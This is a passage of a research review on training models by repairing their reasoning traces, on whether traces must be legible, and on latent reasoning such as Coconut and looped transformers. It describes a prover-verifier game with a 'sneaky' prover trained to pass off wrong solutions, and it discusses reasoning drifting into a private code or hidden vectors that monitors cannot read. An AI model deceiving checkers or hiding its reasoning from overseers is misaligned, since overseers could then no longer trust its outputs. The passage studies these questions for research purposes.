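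LEAF still requires a right-or-wrong verdict on each attempt. For mathematics, that verdict was the only outside information it used, and LEAF's entire lead over GRPO on Qwen came from mathematics. This is encouraging because outcome reward uses the same information. However, after training with LEAF, the models wrote answers 1.6 times as long as before, and across the methods tested, longer answers went with larger gains. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from extra computation rather than from lessons about particular mistakes.

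### Lessons written in plain language

A developer can also store what a model learns as text instead of changing its weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this by improving the prompt. A system tries a few training examples, and a model reads the resulting reasoning, the scores and any comments from the evaluator. The model then works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those examples, it joins a pool of candidates. GEPA keeps prompts that do best on particular examples, even if their average score is lower, so that it can build on several strategies.

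One of the systems answered questions that require facts from several documents. GEPA produced an instruction for it not to repeat the original question in its second search. For example, if the first document gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the second search should name the region.

Across six tasks with Qwen3-8B, the average score was 45.2% with the original prompts, 48.9% after GRPO and 54.9% with GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, and GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, with its largest leads on two that involve finding facts in several documents. In mathematics, it was less than a point ahead on one benchmark and 6 points behind on AIME 2025. Written advice seems to help most when a system is using a poor strategy that a few sentences can fix, and is less clearly a substitute for training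 when the difficulty lies in long reasoning.

GEPA had labeled training examples, and its evaluators provided comments as well as scores. Another prompt-writing method, MIPROv2, had the same labeled examples and averaged 47.8%, so the labels alone don't explain GEPA's result. Agrawal and colleagues did not test how much of the remaining difference came from reading the model's reasoning and how much from the evaluators' comments.

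*Metacognitive Reuse* (Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) turns reasoning traces into a handbook of reusable methods, called *behaviors*. A model solves a problem, criticizes its solution and writes short instructions that might help with similar problems. One instruction is to count possibilities systematically to avoid missing any or counting any twice. With relevant instructions in the prompt, models needed up to 46% fewer tokens to reach similar or better accuracy.

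The handbook also helped a model with problems it had already tried. On AIME 2024, using the handbook gave up to 10% higher accuracy than asking the model to criticize and revise its earlier attempt. But the comparison was uneven, because the handbook drew on 16 attempts at each problem while the revision method had only one, and the model wrote more when it used the handbook.

Didolkar and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to premise 2. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote two sets of solutions, one with the handbook and one without, and they trained smaller models on each set. The models trained on the handbook solutions were more accurate at nearly every length limit, and wrote less. Yet the two sets had almost the same proportion of right answers, 44.4% and 42.7%. The researchers had not filtered either set for correctness, and the model had written the handbook without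 an answer key. Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that lessons drawn from traces can improve training without outside information about the answers.

It does not show that a model can find its own errors, because a useful instruction can come from a correct solution as easily as from a faulty one. Other results are less favorable to lessons that models write. Chen and colleagues' survey reports that on SkillsBench, a benchmark for written procedures that AI agents use, procedures written by people raised success rates by 16.2 points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain.

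### What traces may fail to teach

The survey also describes research on procedures that a model can carry out but cannot learn through fine-tuning on written examples. For instance, a model trained on many traces that record every step of a successful search would still not be able to search that way by itself, even if a program had confirmed each result. If this is right, correcting the traces would not help.

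Self-distillation has a different weakness. A teacher that has seen the solution tends to write more briefly and directly, so the student may learn the teacher's style instead of the reasoning that leads to the answer. The survey reports that the basic method consistently fails on models that reason at length, because it disrupts how they reflect on their work. Hübotter and colleagues found that their method produced answers less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, with less repetition and fewer expressions such as "Wait". They regard this as more efficient reasoning, but von Recum and colleagues found that such expressions seem to help models recover from errors. A model that loses them may therefore do worse on problems where its first approach fails. LEAF made answers longer, but its tests used Qwen3 with thinking mode off, so they don't show how it would affect long traces.

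Without an answer key, training that bases rewards on a model's confidence also tends to reinforce the mistakes the model is most confident about. The survey describes one method, Self-Verified Distillation, that improved results in mathematics, science and programming without known answers. The model checks its own solutions and is trained on those that pass. But this method selects complete solutions and does not repair faulty ones. InT is the most direct test of repair, and most of the benefit disappeared when the reference solution was removed. Developers have reference solutions for many mathematics problems, but not for most of the work that people want models to do.

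## Whether the benefit depends on the text making sense

Premise 3 is that repairing a trace helps only if the model can read it. Some researchers have trained models on reasoning that was wrong, scrambled or about a different problem, and some of those models did as well as models trained on sound reasoning. Written steps might therefore help for reasons that have little to do with their content, in which case correcting the content would achieve little.

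### Reasoning about the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The models had about 380 million parameters and learned only from maze data. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace was a log of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest value of

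f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The log records each cell that A* adds to the list or finishes exploring, so a program can check every line.

For a second set of models, the researchers shuffled the logs among the mazes. Each of these *swapped* traces was a well-formed record of a search through some other maze, but the path at the end was still correct for the maze the model was given. The researchers later repeated the test by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a much larger pretrained model, on logs written as English sentences. All training mazes were of one type. The table shows how often each model found a valid path.

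| Model | Traces in training | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 million parameters | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| | Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| | Swapped | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| | Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| | Swapped | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

In the small models, swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones, and both worked far better than no trace. When the training mazes could contain loops, models trained on swapped traces scored 89.1% on mazes of the same type, compared with 56.2% for models trained on correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that if performance is the goal, developers don't need to make traces meaningful.

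Part of the swapped models' advantage may come from producing less malformed text. In the first set of small models, 36% of the traces from the model trained on correct logs contained malformed text, compared with 10% of those from the model trained on swapped logs.

The results for Qwen3-8B are much less favorable to swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as largely consistent with the earlier results, because training on swapped traces raised accuracy from 1.3% to 98.0%. But training on paths alone raised it to 99.7%, so the swapped traces added nothing. Training on correct traces beat training on paths alone by 21 points on mazes with long corridors, but did worse on cave-like mazes. The researchers note that Qwen may have practiced on mazes before and needed only to learn the answer format.

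### The same test in arithmetic

Two of the same researchers worked on a follow-up about school arithmetic, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026). The study used a program that generates word problems and can check each step of a solution. One problem asks how many organs there are in a salt marsh, given facts about its manatees and their organs. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. The harder test problems needed up to 23.

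Some models trained on traces from other problems. Others trained on traces in which the words of the first few sentences were shuffled into one unreadable block and the remaining sentences were intact. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
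| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Models scored 81.7% with swapped traces, lower than the 87.6% they scored with no trace. Most of those problems were short enough for the models to solve without useful working. On problems with 15 operations, correct traces raised the score by 74 points compared with no trace, while swapped traces gave no improvement.

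Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because harder arithmetic problems need longer chains of dependent steps, whereas the unfamiliar mazes had new layouts on a grid of the same size. This explanation fits the limit on serial depth. An irrelevant trace gives a model more passes to compute in, but it can't carry an intermediate result from one pass to the next. The form of the answer may matter too. A path is a long list of moves, so a maze model can do some of its working in the answer, while an arithmetic model has to produce one number.

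Scrambling the first tenth of the sentences did no harm, but it also removed little of the reasoning. A valid trace has to begin with a quantity that the problem states outright, so those sentences often contain little beyond copied numbers. Scrambling the first 30% hurt performance substantially, though the model still did much better than one with no trace. It may have used the names and numbers in the scrambled block or relied on the readable sentences that followed.

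The study also found that even the model trained only on valid traces wrote invalid ones when problems became harder. At 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, and just over half of those traces had no error that a reader could detect without comparing them with the problem. The checker was strict, and many of the errors were harmless, such as using the wrong quantity when it happened to have the right value. Still, a developer who kept every repaired trace that led to a correct answer would also keep some faulty reasoning.

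### Traces with wrong answers

Yu, Liang and colleagues used ordinary written reasoning in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026). They had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They then fine-tuned models from three families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on one set or the other. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on wrong-answer traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right-answer traces, and 94.7% of their improvement.

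A 4-billion-parameter model improved by 21.5 points on the problems in its training set after training on wrong solutions, compared with 23.3 points after training on right ones. The models therefore did not simply memorize the wrong answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that models mainly learn from such traces how to break down a problem and keep reasoning through many steps.

This is strong evidence that a trace doesn't have to be correct to be useful for training. It is hardly evidence that legibility doesn't matter, because the wrong solutions were coherent text about the right problem, and one arithmetic slip can make the answer wrong even when the rest of the derivation is sound. The result counts more against premise 2, because if a trace with an error teaches almost as much as one without, fixing the error may add little. That applies most clearly to the models in this study, which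 were mostly base models learning to reason at length. A model that already reasons well may gain more from having a particular step corrected.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tested traces that were wrong from the start. The traces were short templates that name the type of question and quote the facts needed to answer it. In the wrong version, both were incorrect, but the final answer was still right. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning.

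| Questions | Model | No trace | Correct trace | Wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events that overlap in time | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Web search queries | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Simple stories and deductions | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
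| | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Correct traces beat wrong ones in four of the seven comparisons, so the content had no consistent effect. But correct traces did worse than no trace in five of the seven. These models mostly didn't need the written steps, so a test of this kind can't show whether the content matters when a model does need them.

Outcome-reward training has the same problem. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that models could solve many tasks in the ReasoningGym collection without writing any reasoning. Training could therefore raise accuracy while leaving traces that had little effect on the answer or were too vague for a checker to learn anything from.

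### Traces that people find hard to follow

A trace can make sense and still be unpleasant to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compares four kinds of fine-tuning data for the questions about overlapping events: DeepSeek-R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and the short correct templates. The four models tested were Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and all except Qwen3-8B were most accurate when trained on R1's traces.

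The researchers then recruited 100 people and showed each of them five examples of one type of trace. R1's traces, which had trained most of the models best, got the worst ratings. On a five-point scale, they scored between 3.3 and 3.5 on the questions about interpretability, while the correct templates scored between 4.6 and 4.9. Mental demand was 4.65 for R1's traces and 2.31 for the templates.

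But a score of 3.3 to 3.5 is above the middle of the scale, so these readers found R1's traces tiring but not incomprehensible. Emmons and colleagues' language-model grader also rated R1's traces highly legible. The four types of trace also differed greatly in length and content. The summaries had a limit of 100 words and the templates averaged about 45 tokens, whereas R1's traces included false starts and checks. A small model may have learned more from R1's traces because they showed more of the working.

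Other models do seem able to use R1's traces, even though the traces are long, repetitive and tiring for people to read. Roytburg and colleagues compared 12 reasoning models by how much their partial traces helped weaker models finish a problem, and R1 came third.

Reasoning can also make sense to people without being useful to a model that imitates it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes a way for a company to show its model's reasoning without letting competitors train on it. The method moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that supports it. People can read this order easily, and may even prefer it, but a model that imitates it has to state each conclusion before working it out.

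The model's familiarity with the text also matters. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that models learned more from their own traces than from those of the more capable DeepSeek-R1, which differed in notation and in the size of each step. Replacing the meaningful labels that marked parts of a trace with arbitrary words made little difference, but removing the labels hurt performance sharply. A model can apparently learn to use an arbitrary word as a signal if the word always appears in the same role. These results suggest that the text must be legible to the model, but they give little reason to expect that it must be in plain language.

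### Reasoning that looks like nonsense

Some models produce text much stranger than R1's usual traces. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 models and found illegible passages in the traces of many of them, but not in those of Claude models. The models returned to normal language for their final answers. They produced more illegible text on harder questions. When Jose made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%.

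The model may have been able to read the illegible parts and needed them, but deleting them also removed some of its computation and left it with a disjointed trace unlike anything it would normally write. Jose also found no correlation between legibility and accuracy across repeated attempts at the same question. The more readable attempts should have been right more often if plain language helped these models reason, and less often if the strange text were a superior private code.

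### What readable reasoning costs

If readable text made models more capable by itself, developers would not have to reward it separately. DeepSeek did have to. During R1's reinforcement learning, traces tended to mix languages, so the company added a *language-consistency reward*:

R<sub>language</sub> = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace).

When English was the target, a trace with 900 English words out of 1,000 would earn a reward of 0.9. DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. The language became steadily less consistent without the reward but stayed stable with it. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores fell slightly. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company accepted the loss because people prefer the more readable output.

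*Think Natively* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in a 1.5-billion-parameter multilingual model. Without a reward for using the language of the question, the model was more accurate but answered everything in English. An English speaker can still read that, so the reward lowered accuracy by making the model use a language it was worse at.

Even if making reasoning readable slightly lowers performance in one experiment, the finished model may not be worse. R1-Zero, which had no training for readability, scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. An early version of R1, trained on a small set of readable examples, scored only 59.0%, but the released R1 reached 79.8%. R1 had much more training of other kinds, so this doesn't prove that readability had no negative effect. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, below R1-Zero's 75.8%.

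An older experiment by OpenAI found a clearer cost. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a GPT-4-family model on school arithmetic. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy was high but people with limited time found the solutions hard to check. The researchers therefore set up a game between this model, the *prover*, and a smaller *verifier*:

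1. The verifier learns to predict whether solutions from earlier rounds are correct.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. The two steps repeat, so the verifier learns to spot subtler mistakes and the helpful prover learns to write solutions that are easier to check.

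Over the rounds, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones, even though only the small verifier had judged solutions during training. The helpful prover ended up more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this second gap a *legibility tax*. It shrank in later rounds as the helpful prover improved.

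The tax is evidence against any general claim that clearer reasoning makes a model more accurate. It doesn't refute premise 3, because the prover never used its clearer solutions to find and repair its own mistakes. A developer might also avoid the tax without changing how the model reasons. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes training one model only to solve problems and a second to translate its solutions into an easily checked form. People could then read the translation, but the developer would have less reason to keep the original reasoning readable, and a monitor would have to trust the translation.

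### Copying a trace and repairing one

Most of the training experiments tested whether a model benefits from imitating a trace. In the swapped and wrong-fact versions, the trace never helped predict the answer, so training favored ignoring its content. A repair procedure such as Intervention Training, however, requires the model to use the content. A maze model with a swapped trace would have nothing useful to correct, because even a perfect record of the wrong search wouldn't lead it to the right path.

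When He and colleagues replaced whole traces, they found that models trained in the usual way do depend on the content of their traces, at least in mathematics. The closest test of diagnosis is the LEAF experiment in which the teacher did worse with feedback from a different attempt, although it changed the feedback and not the reasoning.

Model size also limits the counter-evidence. The strongest results for swapped traces came from small models that had never learned ordinary language, and their advantage over training without traces disappeared in Qwen3-8B. But one model and one type of task aren't enough to establish a trend.

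The maze study still poses a serious challenge, because outcome reward worked well on models with meaningless traces. It raised the swapped model from 83.3% to 99.5% on mazes like those in training, while the model trained on correct traces rose from 79.9% to 89.6%. Outcome reward also made correct traces less reliable in the models trained on mazes with loops, where the share of right answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4% on the same type of maze. If this happened in large models, developers could end up with traces that nobody could usefully repair, and they might not miss being able to.

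### A direct test of premise 3

None of these studies applied the same repair procedure to readable and unreadable traces. A researcher could do so with three versions of one model. The first would write plain English. The second would replace each word with another according to a fixed code that the model could learn but a person couldn't read without the key. The third would put the words in random order. The researcher would train all three until they were equally accurate on the same problems, with traces of the same length.

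Before any repairs, the researcher would replace some traces with ones from other problems. If accuracy stayed the same, the model was ignoring its trace, and a failed repair would reveal nothing about whether it could read the text. The main test would then have four steps:

1. Each model reads its failed attempts, chooses a step to replace and writes a new one.
2. It continues from the new step several times, and the researcher trains it on repairs that lead to right answers.
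3. A copy of each model gets the same amount of computation for fresh attempts and trains on the successful ones.
4. The researcher compares all the models on new problems.

If R is accuracy after training on repairs and F is accuracy after training on fresh attempts, the benefit that depends on readable text is

(R<sub>plain</sub> − F<sub>plain</sub>) − (R<sub>scrambled</sub> − F<sub>scrambled</sub>).

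Suppose both models start at 40% and fresh attempts raise both to 45%. If repairs raise the plain model to 55% and the scrambled model to 46%, readable text accounts for 9 points of the gain. If repairs raise both to 55%, readable text accounts for none of the gain, and premise 3 is false.

Puduppully and colleagues' arithmetic problems would suit the experiment because a program can locate the first wrong step and check whether the replacement is valid. This would show whether a model failed to find the error or failed to fix it. Their small models would first need to learn from examples of corrections. A large pretrained model could already criticize plain text, but it would have seen far more English than code, so it might do better in English because it has had more practice.

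The coded version matters most for monitoring. If the model repaired coded traces as well as plain ones, and both much better than scrambled ones, premise 3 would be true. But developers could then let the text drift into a private code that people couldn't read and still keep the whole performance benefit.

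## Latent reasoning and whether it can be corrected in the same way

A model that reasons in internal vectors leaves no text to criticise or edit. Premise 4 is that it therefore cannot repair its reasoning as well as a model that reasons in text. Some latent designs replace written steps altogether, while others add hidden computation between words the model still writes. The premise is much stronger for the first kind.

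### Passing on a vector instead of a word

An ordinary model turns its last internal vector into probabilities, picks a token, and starts the next pass from that token. In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta released Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which skips the token and feeds the last vector straight back into the model as the next input.

To compute 34 − 58 + 71 + 16, a model that reasons in text might write −24 and then read it back. A Coconut model produces a vector that might encode −24, perhaps along with other possible next steps, and uses it as its next input. After a preset number of these steps, often six, a marker switches the model back to text, and it writes its answer.

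A pretrained model has never received its own output vectors as input, so Hao's team introduced them gradually. The model first learned to solve problems with written steps. In the next stage, a vector replaced the first step, and the model learned to write the remaining steps and the answer. Each later stage replaced one more step, until no written steps were left. The vectors only had to help the model predict the text that followed, and nobody specified what they should contain.

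*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) reproduces the original results for GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. ProntoQA and ProsQA are logic tests in which the model follows chains of facts about which categories belong to which.

| Test | No steps | Written steps | Coconut | Coconut without the stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% | 14.4% |
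| ProntoQA | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 52.4% |
| ProsQA | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% | 76.1% |

Coconut was also faster, using about a third as many tokens as written reasoning on GSM8K and a tenth as many on ProntoQA. But its large lead was on ProsQA, where written steps hardly helped, and it did worse than written reasoning on arithmetic, where those steps helped a lot.

### Running the same layers again

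Geiping and colleagues (2025) gave a model more hidden computation by reusing its layers, a design known as *recurrent depth* or a *looped transformer*. As Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* describes it, their model has eight layers. The first two process the input, the middle four form a block that can run repeatedly, and the last two predict the next token. With 25 runs of the middle block, the model does the work of

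2 + (4 × 25) + 2 = 104 layers.

The model stops looping when another run would barely change the vectors, so it can use more computation on some tokens than on others. It has 3.5 billion parameters and scored about 28% on elementary mathematics, compared with 4% for OLMo-7B, an open model twice its size. News reports suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also uses loops.

A looped model still writes a token after each set of loops, and only the token goes back to the bottom of the stack. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, send both the token and the last vector. If e is the vector for the new token and h is the last internal vector from the previous position, the next input is

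(W<sub>H</sub> h) ⊙ σ(W<sub>G</sub> e).

W<sub>H</sub> and W<sub>G</sub> are learned matrices, σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The token therefore controls how much of each number in the old vector is kept. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extends the idea by letting each part of the stack also read what its own layer and higher ones computed at the previous position.

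A person can still read the text these models write, but the words are no longer the only thing that reaches the next step.

### Bits stored and bits used

Researchers who favor latent reasoning often point out how little information a token carries. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(100,000) bits, or about 16.6. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many.

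That ratio overstates what a model loses by writing. Later positions can still read the cached vectors of earlier ones, and the model has to write a result down only when it needs to process it again from the first layer. Written tokens also accumulate. A trace of 1,000 tokens can carry up to 16,600 bits, and the model can reread all of it.

A vector's storage space is also only an upper limit on the information it carries. Many small differences between vectors may have no effect on later layers, and a model has to learn to store useful information there and read it back. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* includes the reply that tokens may just sort vectors into the categories that matter, so little of value is lost. But Arike thinks words built for human speech are unlikely to be the best language for a model.

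*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) gives direct evidence that a model can leave most of the space unused. Jin, Yang and Wang trained a Coconut version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose latent vectors have 2,048 numbers each. Replacing all of these vectors with random ones of the same size at the end of training changed none of the model's answers on ProsQA.

### How long the hidden chain can get

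Arike estimates 470 operations for Qwen3-235B by counting five large operations in each of the model's 94 layers, three for attention and two for the feed-forward part. If the model fed its last vector back in as input, as Coconut does, its hidden reasoning would pass Arike's 10,000-operation threshold for neuralese at the 22nd step.

Sheffield and colleagues count smaller operations. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, they estimate the depth as

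L × (4 log<sub>2</sub> d + log<sub>2</sub> S + 17),

rounding each logarithm up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add many numbers in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on, so a sum of 4,096 numbers takes only 12 rounds. A 94-layer model with vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 94 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 7,708. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. With 100 latent steps, the 94-layer model would reach 770,800.

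Depth multiplies in this way because a vector that returns to the bottom of the stack can go through every layer again. Older recurrent designs instead pass information sideways from one token to the next. In the analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this limits a hidden path through L layers and T tokens to at most about L + T steps. For 94 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 1,094 steps, compared with 94,000 when the vector returns to the bottom after each token.

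The full-bandwidth transformer does hardly any more computation per token than an ordinary model. Both run through all their layers once per token, but the full-bandwidth model can pass a result back to its lower layers without writing it out. The depth of its hidden computation therefore grows with the length of its output, even though it writes normal text.

### Accuracy against written reasoning

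Until recently, latent methods fell further behind written reasoning as models grew beyond a billion parameters. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) introduces LOTUS, a method that narrows the gap. LOTUS puts blocks of blank positions between the question and the answer, one block for each reasoning step, and runs the model over all the blocks several times. Training teaches the model to predict the matching token of a written solution at each position. At test time, the model answers directly from the vectors at those positions, without writing the tokens.

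With Llama 3.2 3B, LOTUS came within one point of written reasoning on GSM8K and did better on average on other mathematics tests. Its reasoning was 2.5 times as fast as written reasoning when the written steps were compact equations, and 6.9 times as fast when they were ordinary sentences.

This saves time, but not necessarily computation. Writing 100 tokens takes 100 passes, each over one new position. Running six times over 100 blank positions takes only six passes but processes 600 positions. Chips can process many positions in parallel, so the answer comes sooner even though the model may do more arithmetic. LOTUS therefore has not matched written reasoning at equal computation. GSM8K is also an easy test by current standards.

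Wang and colleagues compare models on more equal terms. Their feedback adds less than 1% to the computation per token and improved mathematics and programming results over ordinary decoding with the same weights. Their billion-parameter models matched or approached standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. Extra computation during training offset part of that advantage. In one run, 75% of batches needed one pass, 22% two and 3% three, for an average of 1.28, so the method saved more data than computation.

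Other strong results combine hidden and written reasoning. *LaTER* (2026) explores a problem in vectors for a limited time, then writes out a derivation to check its work. It scored 80.0% on AIME 2025, 10 points above standard written reasoning, with 33% fewer tokens. In *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a coding model did best with one extra loop, and using looping and written reasoning together improved results by more than their separate gains combined.

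If latent reasoning succeeds in this combined form, the model will still have a trace to edit. But Wang and colleagues' models often wrote shorter traces, so the trace may contain less of the reasoning.

### Finding the mistake

To repair latent reasoning, a model or developer must first find where it went wrong. The simplest way to decode the reasoning is with the model's own output step, which turns any vector into a list of likely tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, applied this method to Coconut and CODI, another latent reasoner. CODI learns to reason in text and in vectors at the same time, and training pulls its internal state just before it answers from latent reasoning towards its state just before it answers from written reasoning.

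In one of their problems, someone takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The correct working gives 30 minutes for the crosswords, 40 for the sudokus and 70 in total, and these numbers appeared among the likely tokens for the latent vectors. The researchers then searched for known correct solutions to many problems in the same way. They found the full solution 71% to 93% of the time when the model's answer was right, but only 24% to 36% of the time when it was wrong.

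The search is poorly suited to correcting errors because it looks for steps the researcher already expects, and a model that has gone wrong has probably taken other steps. In a written trace, a reader can find "45" without knowing in advance to look for it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw early signs that people could interpret wrong answers too, but they lacked a reliable method.

A developer could still use the difference between right and wrong answers to train a *latent reward model*, a classifier that predicts from the latent vectors whether the reasoning will succeed. Like a process reward model for text, it could mark reasoning as bad without supplying better reasoning.

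Developers can also make vectors easier to decode. LOTUS trains its vectors to match written reasoning steps, so its output step recovers most of them, and sometimes a valid alternative that was not in the training data. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) describes Render-of-Thought, which turns written reasoning into images and has the model reason in that form, making the steps easier to trace. Text diffusion models produce draft tokens at each round of refinement. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) argues that this Google text diffusion model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but warns that future latent reasoners may not.

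Even a good decoding of LOTUS's vectors can mislead, because LOTUS computes its answer from the vectors and not from the decoded words. A mistake in the words may therefore not be the one that caused a wrong answer. Written reasoning can also be unfaithful, but the model takes the words it has written as input for what it writes next.

### Whether the answer depends on the latent steps

Repair also requires that changing a step can change the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by ending the latent reasoning early. In one problem, someone collects 5 pails of water each morning and 6 each afternoon, with 5 litres in each pail. The model answered 85 after zero or one latent steps, 55 after two, 165 after three, and 55 from then on. The right answer is 55, so the third step replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and the fourth restored it.

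On the logic tests, however, the models often gave the same answer without any latent steps, so a developer would gain nothing by correcting those steps. Either the tests were too easy to require latent steps, or the benefit came from the training rather than from the extra computation at test time.

Jin and colleagues traced how this happens during training. They took ProsQA problems, each of which asks which of two categories something belongs to, and changed one fact so that the other category became correct. A search program confirmed the new answer for 405 problems. The researchers then measured how often a model that had been right about the original problem was also right about the changed one:

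responsiveness = P(right on the changed problem | right on the original).

Between epochs 11 and 20, Coconut's accuracy on the original problems rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. It increasingly kept its old answer when the facts no longer supported it. Late in training, it was right 96.8% of the time after changes that left the answer the same, but 20.9% of the time after changes that reversed it, so changed problems did not simply confuse it.

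Responsiveness fell when vectors replaced written steps. When the third step became latent, it fell most on problems with three reasoning steps and less on longer problems, which still had some text. Delaying the third replacement by six epochs also delayed the main drop by six epochs. CODI, which uses vectors from the start of training, was hardly responsive at any point.

They then changed the training in two ways. The first change gave each new vector a target, the first token of the concept that the missing written step would have reached. The second kept mixing in examples from earlier stages, in which more of the steps were still text. The table gives results for GPT-2.

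| Model | Right on the original | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 76% | 73% |
| Coconut, standard training | 90% | 10% |
| Coconut with both changes | 96% | 28% |
| Same model, only two steps latent | 88% | 56% |

The two changes together improved accuracy and responsiveness, so poor responsiveness is partly due to the training method. But the model responded much better when it wrote out some of its steps, and the model that wrote out all of them responded best, though it was the least accurate.

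The problem does not affect every task. The researchers trained two more Coconut models on the same GSM8K problems, one to choose between two answers and the other to produce a number. As training went on, replacing the latent vectors affected the first model less and the second model more. A model can find a shortcut when it only has to choose between two answers, but it seems to need its intermediate results to produce a number. That is encouraging for correcting latent reasoning in mathematics, but Coconut scored lower than written reasoning when the problems required a number. All these models were small, with at most about a billion parameters.

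### Writing a better vector and continuing from it

A model can correct 45 to 47 in a written trace by replacing one token, but in a latent trace the 45 may be spread across thousands of numbers that also encode the remaining values and what to do next.

Jin and colleagues replaced latent vectors with zeros, averages, random numbers or vectors from other questions, none of which supplies a right value in place of a wrong one. Even so, setting every latent vector to zero turned 18.0% of the wrong answers into right ones on the two-choice version of GSM8K. With only two choices, any edit that changes a wrong answer makes it right. A developer who kept every edit that improved the answer would therefore keep some that didn't correct the reasoning.

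A model could instead write its correction in English and have an *encoder* translate it into vectors. The blog post *How will we do SFT on models with opaque reasoning?* rates this approach poorly because the translation would probably lose too much. A commenter disagrees and estimates that expressing one vector accurately would take on the order of 1,000 tokens, perhaps a paragraph and a small image. That estimate is based on how much a vector can store, so a much shorter translation might be enough if a model uses only a small part of that capacity.

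After an edit, the model has to continue reasoning without losing the correction. Zou and colleagues argue that text has an advantage here because writing a token clears away small errors. If a model is 95% sure of −24 on one attempt and 80% sure on another, it can write the same −24 both times, and the next step starts from the same token. A latent reasoner carries the difference forward. With random noise of variance σ² in each of a vector's d numbers at every step, their expected squared error after M steps is

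dσ² × (1 − K<sup>2M</sup>) / (1 − K²),

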